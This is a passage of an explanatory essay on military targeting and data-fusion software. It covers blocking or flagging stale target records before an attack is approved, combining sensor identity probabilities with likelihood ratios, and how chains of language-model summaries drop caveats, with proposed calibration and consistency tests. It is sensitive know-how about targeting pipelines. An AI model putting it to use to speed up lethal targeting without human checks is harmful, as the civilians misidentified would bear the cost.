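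Most of these objections are much weaker for a planned attack on a building. If each comparison with a recent image takes 20 minutes, staff could clear all 49 map warnings in about 16 hours of work and all 420 age warnings in 140 hours, or about a day for 20 people. It would make sense to block both kinds for such targets, because the map check alone misses 20 of the 50 wrong records.

Anyone lifting the block should have to attach evidence that could have confirmed the warning, such as an image taken since the last check. A commander who wants to proceed without such evidence should have to give a reason, and somebody outside the team that proposed the target should have to agree. For defence against an incoming missile, an advisory warning is more sensible, and the block should be reserved for faults that the crew can fix beforehand. For example, a ship's crew could be required to test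 its transponder query before switching the guns to automatic.

Whichever design a force chooses, an unresolved warning should stay attached to the target all the way to the person who approves the attack. If an analyst sees "last confirmed ten years ago" but the commander sees only a symbol, the software has removed the warning before the commander could consider it.

### What a fusion program needs

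A program that combines reports needs more exact information than the officer, who can ask a colleague what "probable" meant. For a position, it needs the estimate, the error covariance matrix, and the time of the observation. For identity, it needs a score for every possible type, because combining only the highest-scoring labels can give the wrong answer.

Suppose two sensors look at the same vehicle, their errors are independent, and launchers, flatbeds and buses are equally common on the road. Each sensor reports these probabilities:

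| | Launcher | Flatbed | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Second sensor | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Both combined | 10% | 80% | 10% |

To combine them, the program multiplies the two figures in each column and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The vehicle is probably a flatbed, which both sensors rated as plausible. If each sensor had sent only its most likely label, the program would have received "launcher" and "bus", and could have detected the disagreement but not recovered the correct answer.

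Even probabilities can lead to errors when a program has no information about what went into them. Suppose two independent sensors with the earlier error rates both raise an alarm, and each correctly reports a 27% chance of a launcher. If the fusion program multiplies these figures in the same way as before, it gets 12%, so two agreeing alarms appear to make a launcher less likely than one alarm does.

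The mistake is that both sensors had already allowed for the scarcity of launchers, so the program counted it twice. The correct answer is 87%. To get there, each sensor should send its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the alarm is for a launcher than for anything else. Here that is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The program starts from the odds of 1 to 49 on this road and multiplies by 18 for each alarm:

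(1/49) × 18 × 18 = 6.6, or a probability of 87%

If the traffic changes, the program can replace the 1/49 without asking the sensors for anything new.

This holds only for independent alarms, so each report needs the identifier of the original observation and a list of anything else it shares with other reports, such as a map, an alignment survey or a set of training pictures. If the sender doesn't know what is shared, the report should mark the dependence as unknown, because a program may take a blank field to mean that the reports share nothing. The program can then use a cautious method, such as covariance intersection for positions.

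Receiving programs also need a way to represent "none of these". Otherwise, a program with a category for buses but none for ice-cream vans may combine ten reports about an ice-cream van and assign a very high probability to "bus".

### Language models and chains of summaries

A language model can read the officer's version of the report, but like a human reader, it may misread the probability that "very likely" stands for. Its training text includes the phrase in weather forecasts, court judgements and advertisements, which don't follow Directive 203. Staff can put the directive's table into the model's instructions, but giving the model the percentage is simpler.

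Before relying on a model, a force could also give it Samet's two tasks. Testers would ask the model which of two reports better supports an attack, then ask in separate sessions for the probability that each report is true, and count how often the answers conflict. They could change "B3" to "F3", or "80%" to "very likely", without changing anything else. They should also add a copy of an existing report under a different unit's name, but with the same observation identifier, and check that the model's probability doesn't rise.

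A model's statement that it is 90% confident needs the same calibration test as a classifier's score, using reports like those the model will read in service. The statement should also be checked for what the 90% measures. The figure may be the probability that the model correctly summarised a report of a launcher, while the report has only a 70% chance of being true. If the next program treats 90% as the probability that the launcher is there, it could recommend an attack that the evidence doesn't support.

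Errors like this become more likely when one program summarises for another. The radar's software might produce "launcher 70%, flatbed 25%, one scan, alignment not checked". A first summary could shorten this to "probable launcher", which covers anything from 55% to 80%. A second could turn it into "launcher reported on the northern road", and a third, which also has the brigade's version, into "two reports of a launcher". Each edit looks reasonable, but the last message omits the flatbed and the unchecked alignment, and it counts one radar scan twice.

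Information theory sets a limit on what later programs can recover. Let X be what the lorry really is, Y the original report and Z the summary. If the summariser knows nothing about the lorry except what is in the report, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information, I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the lorry than the report did, and it reveals less if it omits something relevant. A more capable model at the end of the chain may notice that "two reports" is suspiciously vague, but it can't work out the omitted 25% figure.

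Small losses add up over several steps. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular caveat, and the steps are independent, the caveat survives five summaries 59% of the time. With a 98% chance per step, it would survive 90% of the time.

Caveats are safer in separate fields than in model-written summaries. Software can copy the probability, the alternatives, the observation identifier, the time and the list of unchecked items unchanged from one message to the next, alongside the models' text. A program later in the chain should calculate from those fields and use the text only for context. A model can add a comment explaining why a figure may be wrong, but it should not be able to overwrite the figure.

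Staff can test whether a reporting chain preserves caveats by inserting 100 invented reports into an exercise. Each report would contain one decisive detail, such as "patrol saw pipes under the cover", and staff would count how many of those details still appear in the recommendation on the officer's screen.
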